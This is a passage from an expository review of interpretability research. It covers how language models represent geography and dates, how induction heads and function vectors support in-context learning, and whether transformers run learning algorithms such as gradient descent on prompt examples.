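For year of death, the R² of the article vectors is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. For places, Llama-2 is clearly more precise, although even its median error is greater than the distance from Paris to Marseille. The article vectors also have an advantage because each is already matched to the right Paris or Alexander, whereas Llama-2 has to infer this from the name. Their results show that word associations are enough for a fairly good map, but don't show that Llama-2 encodes only word associations.

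Barenholtz also found that the names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western places were closer to the names of American universities such as Purdue. A probe can combine many such associations into an estimate of longitude, even though none of these words refers to a coordinate.

### How co-occurrence produces circles and maps

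Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why these layouts appear. Standard methods for training word embeddings approximately look for vectors whose dot products match

M(i, j) ≈ log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

where P(i, j) measures how often words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) how often each occurs at all. M is positive for words that occur together more often than chance. For months, M depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar. January and February occur together about as often as November and December.

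The four seasons make a simple example. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter have exactly these dot products. They lie on a circle in calendar order, though M contains only how strongly each pair is associated. In the same way, apart from a constant factor, the vector for month m is

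[a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …]

If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the amplitude aₙ of the nth wave is roughly √(2σ / (1 + π²σ²n²)), where a larger σ means a slower falloff. The slowest wave is the strongest, so the months mainly form a circle, with ripples from the faster waves. A linear probe can recover a date or a coordinate from these vectors because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line.

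Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. The real curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail. For the US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance, and calculated patterns that vary slowly across the map. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, showed similar patterns.

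The months also still formed a circle after all the statistics on which months occur together were removed. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and thousands of other words are also seasonal. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months recovered their order, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not. The model can therefore place the months correctly without having stored that March follows February.

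In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere. They built word embeddings from four public-domain astronomy books, and the embeddings placed celestial objects roughly where they are in the sky. The average cosine between an object's recovered and true positions was 0.55 (1 is a perfect match). Five of the seven language models they examined had the wave pattern that the theory predicts for a sphere.

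The theory is proved only for word embeddings, but language models also use context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma's representations of the months come closer to forming a circle from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues do not explain this change.

### Having a map and using one

In *muddles about models*, an October 2023 reply to Gurnee and Tegmark, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted their results but denied that the correlations amounted to a map. He pointed out that their plot put many North American cities in the Atlantic. His co-author Ernest Davis proposed asking the model how far one of those cities is from a correctly placed one, to see whether the answer matches the misplaced position. Davis was confident that it wouldn't, and took this as a sign that the model doesn't use the map.

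The cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than Marcus suggests. If a regression can't determine whether a place is in America or Europe, it predicts a point in between to keep its squared error low, even if the language model never represents the place as being at sea. Davis also complained that the model's longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees without wrapping around, but Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale when they fitted the probe.

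Testing whether a model uses the information it encodes about places and dates requires interventions. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose activity tracks location or date. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 the title and creator of a song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and held one date neuron at different values. For all three types of work, this could change the decade the model predicted. Disabling one location neuron damaged the model's predictions of climate codes most, and disabling another often hurt its predictions of the word "Europe". These location results come from the passages where disabling each neuron did the most harm, so they show that the model uses the neurons in some contexts, but not how often.

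Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, shifted the activations for people's names along a direction for birth year. The birth year Llama-2 gave moved with the shift, with a rank correlation of 0.84, and the death year moved too, with a correlation of 0.68. The direction may encode a person's era rather than their birth year specifically, but a model that reasoned consistently would also give a later death year to someone born later.

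*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) tested positions in a described scene instead of geography. It reports that moving an object within the model's internal layout changed the direction the model gave in 446 of 600 cases. The edit worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5 times in 100 for "behind".

Researchers did not move a city and then ask for its distance from another in any of these experiments, so Davis's test has still not been done. There is better evidence that models use dates than that they use a map.

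### How much of the map comes from the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised a further problem, that the probe could draw a recognisable world map even if the model had no information about where the countries are. If the model has a separate feature for each country, and these features have no geometric relation to each other, the probe can still learn from its training examples to add 2 degrees of longitude for France and 138 for Japan. It will then put every place near the centre of its country.

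Barenholtz calculated that a probe that gave every place the average coordinates of its country would have an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's scores. Predicting the year of a person's death from the century alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, but leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance. The probe tended to put a left-out country in the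 right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since features for larger regions could produce the same result.

When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the data used to fit the probe, R² for the 7-billion-parameter model fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average. The longitude result is hard to interpret, because the probe would fail even if the model had a perfect internal globe. A linear probe fitted to the other continents couldn't learn that longitude jumps from 180 to −180 on the way to the Americas. Latitude has no such jump, so the latitude failure is better evidence that the model lacks a single north–south direction for the whole world.

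Other results suggest that the probe doesn't supply all of the structure it finds. When Barenholtz removed all linear information about countries from Llama-2's activations, a new probe could still partly order places within each country, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, did not fit a probe. They subtracted the vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones and ranked other texts along the resulting direction. This recovered a meaningful chronological order in collections such as presidential speeches, without using dates for the texts in between.

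### What a map made from text implies

The world map in Llama-2 is probably a mixture of strong regional groupings, some finer ordering within them, and an overall layout that depends heavily on the probe. Answer retrieval explains this kind of structure poorly, because a model can recover the order of the months from how they co-occur with words like "ski", without any statistics on which months occur together. To do so, it has to extract a pattern that no single sentence states.

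But a supporter of interpolation between examples can accept this. On that view, a model relates things by similarity, and co-occurrence statistics turn similarity into distance. If Lyon shares contexts with both Paris and Marseille, its vector will end up near both. In the network that learned addition mod 113, by contrast, neighbouring numbers could be on opposite sides of a circle. The map also doesn't need updating during a task, whereas Othello-GPT's board changes after every move. A layout of stored facts therefore barely tests template retrieval, which is a claim about stored procedures.

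Interpolation between similar stored examples would be a poorer explanation if the model calculated distances from its internal map. Changing one town's position on that map would then change the model's answers about that town's distance from many others, each by the right amount.

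## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

A model's knowledge of places and dates comes from its training data and is the same for every prompt. But a prompt can introduce something new, such as an invented name or a made-up rule with a few examples, and language models can often use it immediately. This is called in-context learning, because the model uses information from the prompt without any change to its weights. It matters for the retrieval view because the information a model needs may be in the prompt but not in its training data.

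### Copying with two attention heads

The induction head is the best-understood mechanism for in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied it in models trained at Anthropic. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

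In the random string "lamp seven Rome fork lamp", the previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it. The position of "seven" therefore holds a record of "lamp", and the position of "Rome" holds a record of "seven". At the final "lamp", the induction head compares the current token with these records. It finds a match at the position of "seven", attends to that position and copies "seven", which raises the score of "seven" as the next token. If the text continues with "seven", the same steps give "Rome" and then "fork", so the two heads can repeat a passage of any length.

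Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by how they behave on repeated strings of random tokens. The models' vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10²⁴ different five-token strings, but the small models trained on only about 10 billion tokens. A random string therefore almost certainly doesn't appear in the training data, so the model can't have stored its continuation.

### A jump early in training

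Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. To measure how much a model gained from context, they compared its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 and then stayed there. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so a difference of 0.4 means that p is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

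Induction heads formed during the same period, and the models' predictions changed as expected if these heads were responsible. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

A one-layer model can't combine a previous-token head with an induction head, and the one-layer models never showed the jump in how much they gained from context. The researchers then changed the design so that a single head could match on the token before the one it attends to. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This is better evidence that induction heads cause the gain than the timing alone, because the researchers changed how easily the heads could form and the gain changed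 with it.

They also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the gain from context came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced the gain, but their share of it is harder to determine because attention and MLP layers can produce some of the gain together.

The evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each one's training, and they describe this evidence as correlational. They suggest another possible explanation, that training might reach a point where heads in different layers can start to work together, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

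The researchers did find heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that do more than copy exact tokens. One head that passes the random-token test also attends to the matching word when a sentence appears in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. Such heads seem to match by meaning as well as by exact token, but the researchers picked them as examples, so the results don't show how common such heads are.

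### Ablations in later models

Other researchers have since removed induction heads from somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on synthetic sequences. Without induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance and the largest did only slightly better, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that removing induction heads reduced models' ability to recall a list in order more than removing random heads did. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes similar results from Crosbie and Shutova on a range of language and pattern tasks.

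Copying and learning from examples also depend on components other than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the strongest induction head in each of eight small models, and then the MLP layer at the same depth. Losing the MLP layer hurt copying as much or more. That comparison is hard to interpret because an MLP layer is a much larger part of the network than one head, so removing it may do more general damage. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with heads that carry a task's identity. In all three of its models, removing the task-identity heads did more harm to learning a task from a few examples.

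This doesn't necessarily contradict Olsson and colleagues, whose score instead measures how much easier ordinary text becomes to predict as it goes on. Much of that improvement could come from repeated names and phrases, while learning a new task from examples requires more than repetition. Barez and colleagues conclude that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still works by matching repeated sequences.

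### Fitting a function to the prompt

In 2022, three groups of researchers studied whether a transformer can run a learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt. They mainly used linear regression. Each example pairs a list of numbers x with an output y = w · x, which is calculated by multiplying each number in x by the matching weight in w and adding the results. Each prompt uses a different w and doesn't include it, so the network has to use the examples to predict y for a new x.

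In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer from scratch on such prompts, with 20 numbers in each input. They scaled the error so that always answering 0 would score 1. After 40 examples, the network's error was 0.0006. Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function, reaches an error of 0 after 20 examples, because there are as many equations as unknown weights.

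The network had seen 32 million different values of w in training. If it had used the best of these for each prompt, its error would have been about 0.2. Another copy was trained on only 10,000 values and did about as well as the original, even though using the best of those values would have given an error of about 0.5. So the network was not retrieving a stored w.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether the network relied on the prompt example most similar to the new input. They gave all the examples the same pattern of positive and negative signs, so that the new input was unlikely to be close to any of them. The error after 40 examples was still only 0.004, far lower than a method based on the nearest examples would achieve.

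The researchers trained other transformers on more complicated functions. One learned to fit small decision trees, with an error of 0.12 after 100 examples in its prompt. XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees, had an error of 0.31 even when the researchers simplified its inputs. The transformer had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on a huge number of trees of exactly this kind.

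Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, tried to identify the algorithm by comparing a transformer's predictions with those of textbook methods. The most informative prompts have too few examples to determine w. If the only example is x = (1, 2) and y = 5, then w could be (1, 2) or (5, 0). Least squares, in its usual form, picks the w whose entries have the smallest sum of squares, which is (1, 2). The predictions of their 16-layer transformer consistently fit this choice, and were much closer to those of least squares than to those of nearest neighbours or a single step of gradient descent. When the researchers added noise to the examples, the predictions instead matched ridge regression, which penalises large w, with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

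The method also depended on the number of layers in the network. A one-layer transformer was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

Probes found traces of the calculation inside the network. The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, which both gradient descent and least squares use, became readable around layer 7. The weight vector w, which depends on that sum, became readable later, as expected, around layer 12. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Othello-GPT's board, because the probes needed a hidden layer to read the values accurately and the researchers didn't edit the values to see whether the predictions changed.

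### One attention layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent trains neural networks by adjusting their weights step by step. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

The squared error of a linear function on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

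and its gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, is Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. If w starts at 0, the gradient is −Σ yᵢxᵢ. A step of size η in the opposite direction therefore gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x_q is

w · x_q = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

A linear attention head can compute the right-hand side without explicitly computing w. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which normally makes attention weights positive and makes them add up to 1. If each example's token holds both xᵢ and yᵢ, the head gives that example an attention weight of xᵢ · x_q, multiplies the weight by yᵢ, adds up the results and scales the sum by η to get the prediction.

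Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so that y = 2x, and the new input is 3. With η = 1/5, the head computes (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3)/5 = 30/5 = 6, which is correct. One step is enough only because 1/5 is the ideal step size for these examples. With η = 1/10, the first layer predicts 3. It also subtracts its predictions for the examples from their y values, leaving 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 4. Each further layer halves the remaining error, so a second layer adds 1.5 to the prediction and a third adds 0.75, for a total of 5.25.

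Von Oswald and colleagues found that training produces this mechanism, at least in a very simple network. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, and after rescaling, its weights closely matched those they had worked out by hand. A layer that used the average of the two sets of weights worked just as well. The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training. Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent and closely matched a faster version of it that also transforms the inputs.

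In another experiment, each x and each y had its own token, which is closer to how text works. The network's first layer learned to copy each y to the position of its x, much as a previous-token head does, and the next layer carried out one gradient step. The account fits ordinary softmax attention less well, since a single softmax head couldn't match a gradient step, and two heads came closer but still didn't match it.

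Supporters of the interpolation view can also cite this formula. The product xᵢ · x_q measures similarity, so the prediction is a sum of known answers weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that one step is equivalent to kernel smoothing, an old statistical method based on similarity. But unlike an average, this sum can fall outside the range of the known answers, because the weights don't have to add up to 1. In the example, the answers 2 and 4 have weights of 0.6 and 1.2, which give a prediction of 6. With several layers, the weight of each example also depends on all the other examples, so similarity to the new input no longer explains the prediction by itself.

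### Choosing a known task or solving a new one

A network doesn't always learn a general method from this kind of training. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers on different numbers of regression tasks, with the total number of prompts held constant. With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved as if it weighted its training tasks by how well each fitted the prompt. This is the best possible strategy if every prompt comes from a training task, but it fails on new tasks. Suppose a network was trained only on y = 2x and y = 5x, and the prompt contains (1, 3) and (2, 6). The first function fits better, so for an input of 3 the network would output about 6 instead of the correct 9.

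Networks trained on many tasks could solve new ones. A set of smaller transformers gained this ability at about 2,900 training tasks, and above that number they learned much as they would with an unlimited supply of tasks. To solve new tasks, a network has to depart from the strategy that would be best for its training tasks.

Template retrieval describes networks trained on few tasks almost literally, since they select a function from a fixed store, but it describes networks trained on many tasks less well, since they fit a new function to the examples in the prompt. A language model's training text contains an enormous variety of tasks, some common and others very rare, so the same model might solve some kinds of problem by selecting a stored function and others by fitting a new one.

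### Limits of the gradient-descent account

Even networks that learn a general method depend on the data they trained on. When Garg and colleagues tripled the size of every input, their transformer's error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, but when they tripled w, it rose only to 0.03. Neither change would affect an exact least-squares calculation, but a gradient step with a fixed step size would produce roughly this pattern. If w triples in the earlier example, the pairs become (1, 6) and (2, 12), and a step with η = 1/5 still gives the correct slope of 6. If the inputs triple, the pairs become (3, 6) and (6, 12), and the same step gives a slope of (18 + 72)/5 = 18 instead of 2. Unusually large inputs could also increase a network's error for other reasons, so this result is only weak evidence about the method.

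Training can make in-context learning more general. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) applied a linear attention layer repeatedly and found that more repetitions during training moved it towards a general gradient-descent solver. The layer then did better on unfamiliar data, even when its error on familiar data was already zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sums up this research by describing in-context learning as algorithmic, with the algorithm "shaped by the distribution on which it was learned".

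Researchers still disagree about whether the algorithm is gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) calls the experimental evidence for this unclear and studies a small transformer that might use a direct formula instead. This doubt is weak for von Oswald and colleagues' single linear layer, where the trained weights match the predicted ones, but reasonable for ordinary transformers. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 study of prompts designed to mislead a network. Prompts that misled one transformer often failed to mislead classical algorithms, or even a transformer trained from a different random start, which suggests that they do not all use the same algorithm.

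The larger gap is between these networks and language models, because the networks were trained only on regression problems and so were optimized directly to solve them. Von Oswald and colleagues only hypothesize that language models learn from prompts in a similar way, and Garg and colleagues leave the question open.

### Retrieval from the prompt and from training data

An induction head retrieves an earlier token and copies it, but that token comes from the prompt, whereas the retrieval view is about material absorbed in training. Kambhampati's phrase "n-gram models on steroids" is similarly ambiguous. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can combine evidence from longer and shorter matches, as classical n-gram models do. Those models count word sequences in their training data, while the circuit counts them in the prompt, so it also works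 on sequences that nobody has written before.

The model keeps the procedure for finding and copying from its training. The template-retrieval view can accommodate this, because the procedure is fixed and the prompt supplies the values. Ordinary text also repeats names and phrases often, so the training data contains many examples of the pattern, though no description of the two heads. The regression networks do much more than copy values into a stored solution. Chollet could likewise call their method a template with 20 blanks, one for each weight in w, but the network has to calculate those weights from all the examples together.

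A prompt can also lead a model to retrieve something it learned in training. Garg and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then asks for "chien". The model can't work out "dog" from those pairs, so it must already know the word, and the examples only show that the task is translation. They also cite Min and colleagues, who found tasks on which language models did well even when the example answers were random. The models can't have learned the correct rule from random answers, so the examples probably helped them recognise a task they already knew.

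## Function vectors and the idea of a store of programs

François Chollet thinks learning from a prompt generally means selecting a skill the model already has. He pictures a language model as a store of small programs, with the prompt determining which one runs. In 2023, two research groups found vectors inside language models that seem to make this kind of selection.

### Chollet's picture

Chollet set out the idea of a store of programs in October 2023 in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, an essay on his blog, *Sparks in the Wind*. He starts from word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into vectors. These vectors could be added and subtracted, so that king − man + woman gave a vector close to queen. Adding one fixed vector turned male nouns into their female equivalents, and adding another turned singular nouns into plurals. Chollet argues that language models also learn such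 functions as a by-product of organizing words in a vector space. Because these models have many layers, the functions can be complex enough to call programs, and he thinks a model contains millions of them.

In this picture, a prompt is a search query. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite this in the style of" is the key that locates a program, and Shakespeare and the poem are its inputs. The store is continuous, so slightly different wording leads to a nearby program that behaves slightly differently. A user can also reach points between the stored programs, and so find programs that training did not put there. Chollet presents this as one of several useful mental models. *LLMs as a Repository of Vector Programs* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2024) quotes a shorter version, in which models "fetch the program that your prompt maps to" and execute it on the input.

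Chollet also thinks the store has a strict limit. In a February 2024 remark that Willison reproduces, he wrote that memorization works as long as a system doesn't need to adapt to novelty. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, repeats that language models can't build new programs on the spot and calls them "entirely incapable of performing function composition", or using one function's output as another's input. He exempts test-time adaptation, in which a system trains on the examples in a new problem or searches through many possible solutions, including written chains of reasoning. His limit therefore applies most clearly to a model that answers immediately.

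### One vector in place of the examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model compresses the examples in its prompt into a single vector. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow". They proposed that the earlier layers turn the examples into a vector at the last arrow, which they call a task vector, and that the later layers use it to find the answer for "Corn".

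To separate the two stages, they first ran the examples with a different final word, "Plum", so that the vector couldn't contain anything about corn. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and patched the vector into the arrow at the same layer, so that the later layers had no access to the examples. Across 18 tasks, the seven models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the full prompt. Without the vector, they reached only 10% to 20%.

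The vector could also override the examples in the prompt. In one test, the prompt's examples changed verbs to the past tense, while the patched vector came from prompts that changed verbs to "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two similar tests, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) identified the attention heads that carry this information. For antonyms, they ran GPT-J on prompts containing pairs of opposites and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers so that the pairs no longer followed a rule. While running the model on the shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

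After repeating this on many tasks, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect, out of 448 in the model. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

v(antonym) = ā₁(antonym) + ā₂(antonym) + … + ā₁₀(antonym)

To test it, they added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. Prompted with a single word and no examples, GPT-J then gave the correct antonym 48.2% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French.

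| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The scores with shuffled examples start higher partly because even wrong answers can help a model recognise a familiar task.

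The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J almost never gave the antonym of x on its own. With the antonym vector, it gave the antonym 67.7% of the time.

The function vector must trigger a calculation in later layers, because word2vec-style arithmetic can't explain these results. If adding a vector v turned "happy" into "sad" and "sad" back into "happy", adding it twice would have to change nothing, so v would be zero. Todd and colleagues also found that the vector had much less effect when they added it late in the network, which fits this explanation. The vector is also more than a list of likely answers. When they replaced the antonym vector with a substitute that matched the 100 words it most strongly promoted, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

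Function vectors therefore resemble the keys in Chollet's picture, because they select a procedure that the rest of the network carries out. But these procedures can work very differently. A model has to recall that the capital of France is Paris, because it can't work that out from the word "France", but it could capitalize an unfamiliar word by applying a rule. Function vectors don't show how the later layers do either, and Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't explain how a model forms or uses its task vector.

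### Adding and subtracting functions

Todd and colleagues also tried to combine functions. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one function copies the first item, another copies the last, and a third gives the capital of the first. They combined the three vectors to get a fourth:

v(last capital) = v(first capital) + v(last copy) − v(first copy)

If the vectors have separate parts for choosing an item and transforming it, the result should make the model answer "Paris". The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on five of the eight tasks tested, each applied to the last item in a list.

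| Task | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector from examples | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

In three of the eight tasks, the combined vector did better than ten examples. So some functions have parts that can be combined, though the method did not work well for others, such as translation. But the researchers, rather than the model, combined the vectors. The result for capitals gives Chollet some support. GPT-J could pick the last country and name its capital when given the combined vector, but it often failed to combine the two skills from ten examples.

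### Induction heads or function-vector heads

The heads that Todd and colleagues found mostly attend to the answers in earlier examples, as induction heads do when they copy a token. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the top 2% of heads of each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But heads that scored highly as one kind also tended to score fairly highly as the other, so earlier experiments that removed induction heads may have damaged both mechanisms.

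Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the top heads of one kind while leaving the top 2% of the other kind in place. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads lowered it much more. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

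Induction heads instead mattered more when measured as Olsson and colleagues did, by the gain in predicting ordinary text. This held in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the advantage shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies therefore comes from their use of different measures.

The comparison on the 19 tasks is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads, because researchers choose these heads for their effect on tasks of this kind but choose induction heads for their attention to repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by choosing the heads on some tasks and testing them on others.

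Yin and Steinhardt also tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. They speculate that copying is a simpler mechanism that helps a model develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

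### Tasks that one vector can't capture

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that patching in a single vector fails on some tasks the model can learn from a prompt, which suggests that such a vector can't serve as the key to every program. One of these tasks is to switch the case of a letter in either direction, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". With ten such examples, Llama-7B was right every time. With a task vector, it was 91% accurate when changing letters to capitals and 99% accurate for the reverse, but only 55% accurate when the task included both. On the combined task, it often gave the right letter in the wrong case.

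Dong and colleagues had predicted this failure. They propose that a task vector works like a single example, made by blending all the examples in the prompt. In the account of attention as gradient descent, one example with input p and output q gives the rule

Wx = (p · x) q

The result is a multiple of q whatever x is. If the rule has to turn x into y and y back into x, both must be multiples of q, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the rule twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. A single blended example can therefore perform this swap only by copying its input or reversing its sign.

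Copying and antonyms were exceptions to the failure, and antonyms might work like a reversed sign. The vector reached 73% accuracy on antonyms, compared with 83% for the full prompt, but only 41% on switching verbs to and from their "-ing" forms, compared with 80% for the full prompt. The proof applies to a simplified network, but the pattern in Llama-7B fits it well.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it performs about as well as the full prompt. By that standard, Llama-7B has no single vector for switching case, although it can do the task, so it must be using more information from the examples than one vector holds. This doesn't refute the idea of a store of programs, because a program's key could consist of several vectors.

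Researchers also disagree about what the vector contains. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes the antonym vector as encoding the abstract idea of finding an opposite, independent of particular word pairs. A blend of examples could look much the same, because averaging many pairs would weaken whatever is specific to each one. But if Dong and colleagues are right, the later layers generalize from a compressed example, which is less like looking up a program by its address.

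### Tasks with no stored counterpart

All of these tasks are common in ordinary text, so a model could have learned each of them in training. To test whether a model can go beyond its store, researchers need a task whose program the model is unlikely to have stored. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he reports that language models without test-time adaptation improved only from 0% to around 10% on the first version between 2019 and 2025, while growing about 50,000-fold. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 76% in December 2024, and 88% when given far more computing power. But such scores can't show whether a model built a new program or found a suitable one in its store.

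Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, looked inside models doing a much simpler unfamiliar task, in which every sum is one too high. Given "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", a model should answer 7. Ye and colleagues think this task is probably absent from training data or very rare in it. They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on numbers up to 999, and made sure the correct answer never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't copy it. All six could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

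In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, the researchers compared these prompts with ordinary sums and traced the extra step to three groups of attention heads. They propose that early layers first compute the usual answer, such as 2 for 1 + 1. When the next token is 3 instead, one group of heads records the discrepancy at that position. At the final equals sign, a second group attends to the earlier answers, retrieves the discrepancy and adds 1 to the new sum. A third group, in the last two layers, seems to combine the results. The circuit resembles an induction circuit, except that it carries over an operation instead of a token.

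Ablation supports this account. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 was right 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with those heads' outputs on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time, so its accuracy fell to zero. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

The researchers also added the outputs of nine such heads to a prompt like "2=2, 3=", where the next digit should be 3, and the scores shifted towards 4. For an input x, one head promoted x + 1, one suppressed x, and another promoted every digit greater than x. Like the rules that models use for ordinary arithmetic, these effects give the right answer only when added together.

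The same six heads contributed to sums that were two too high, to multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted by one letter, and to a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet. For the last two, the model kept some accuracy without these heads, so other components must also contribute. The heads therefore help apply a shift to the result of whatever task came before it, rather than storing a solution to off-by-one sums.

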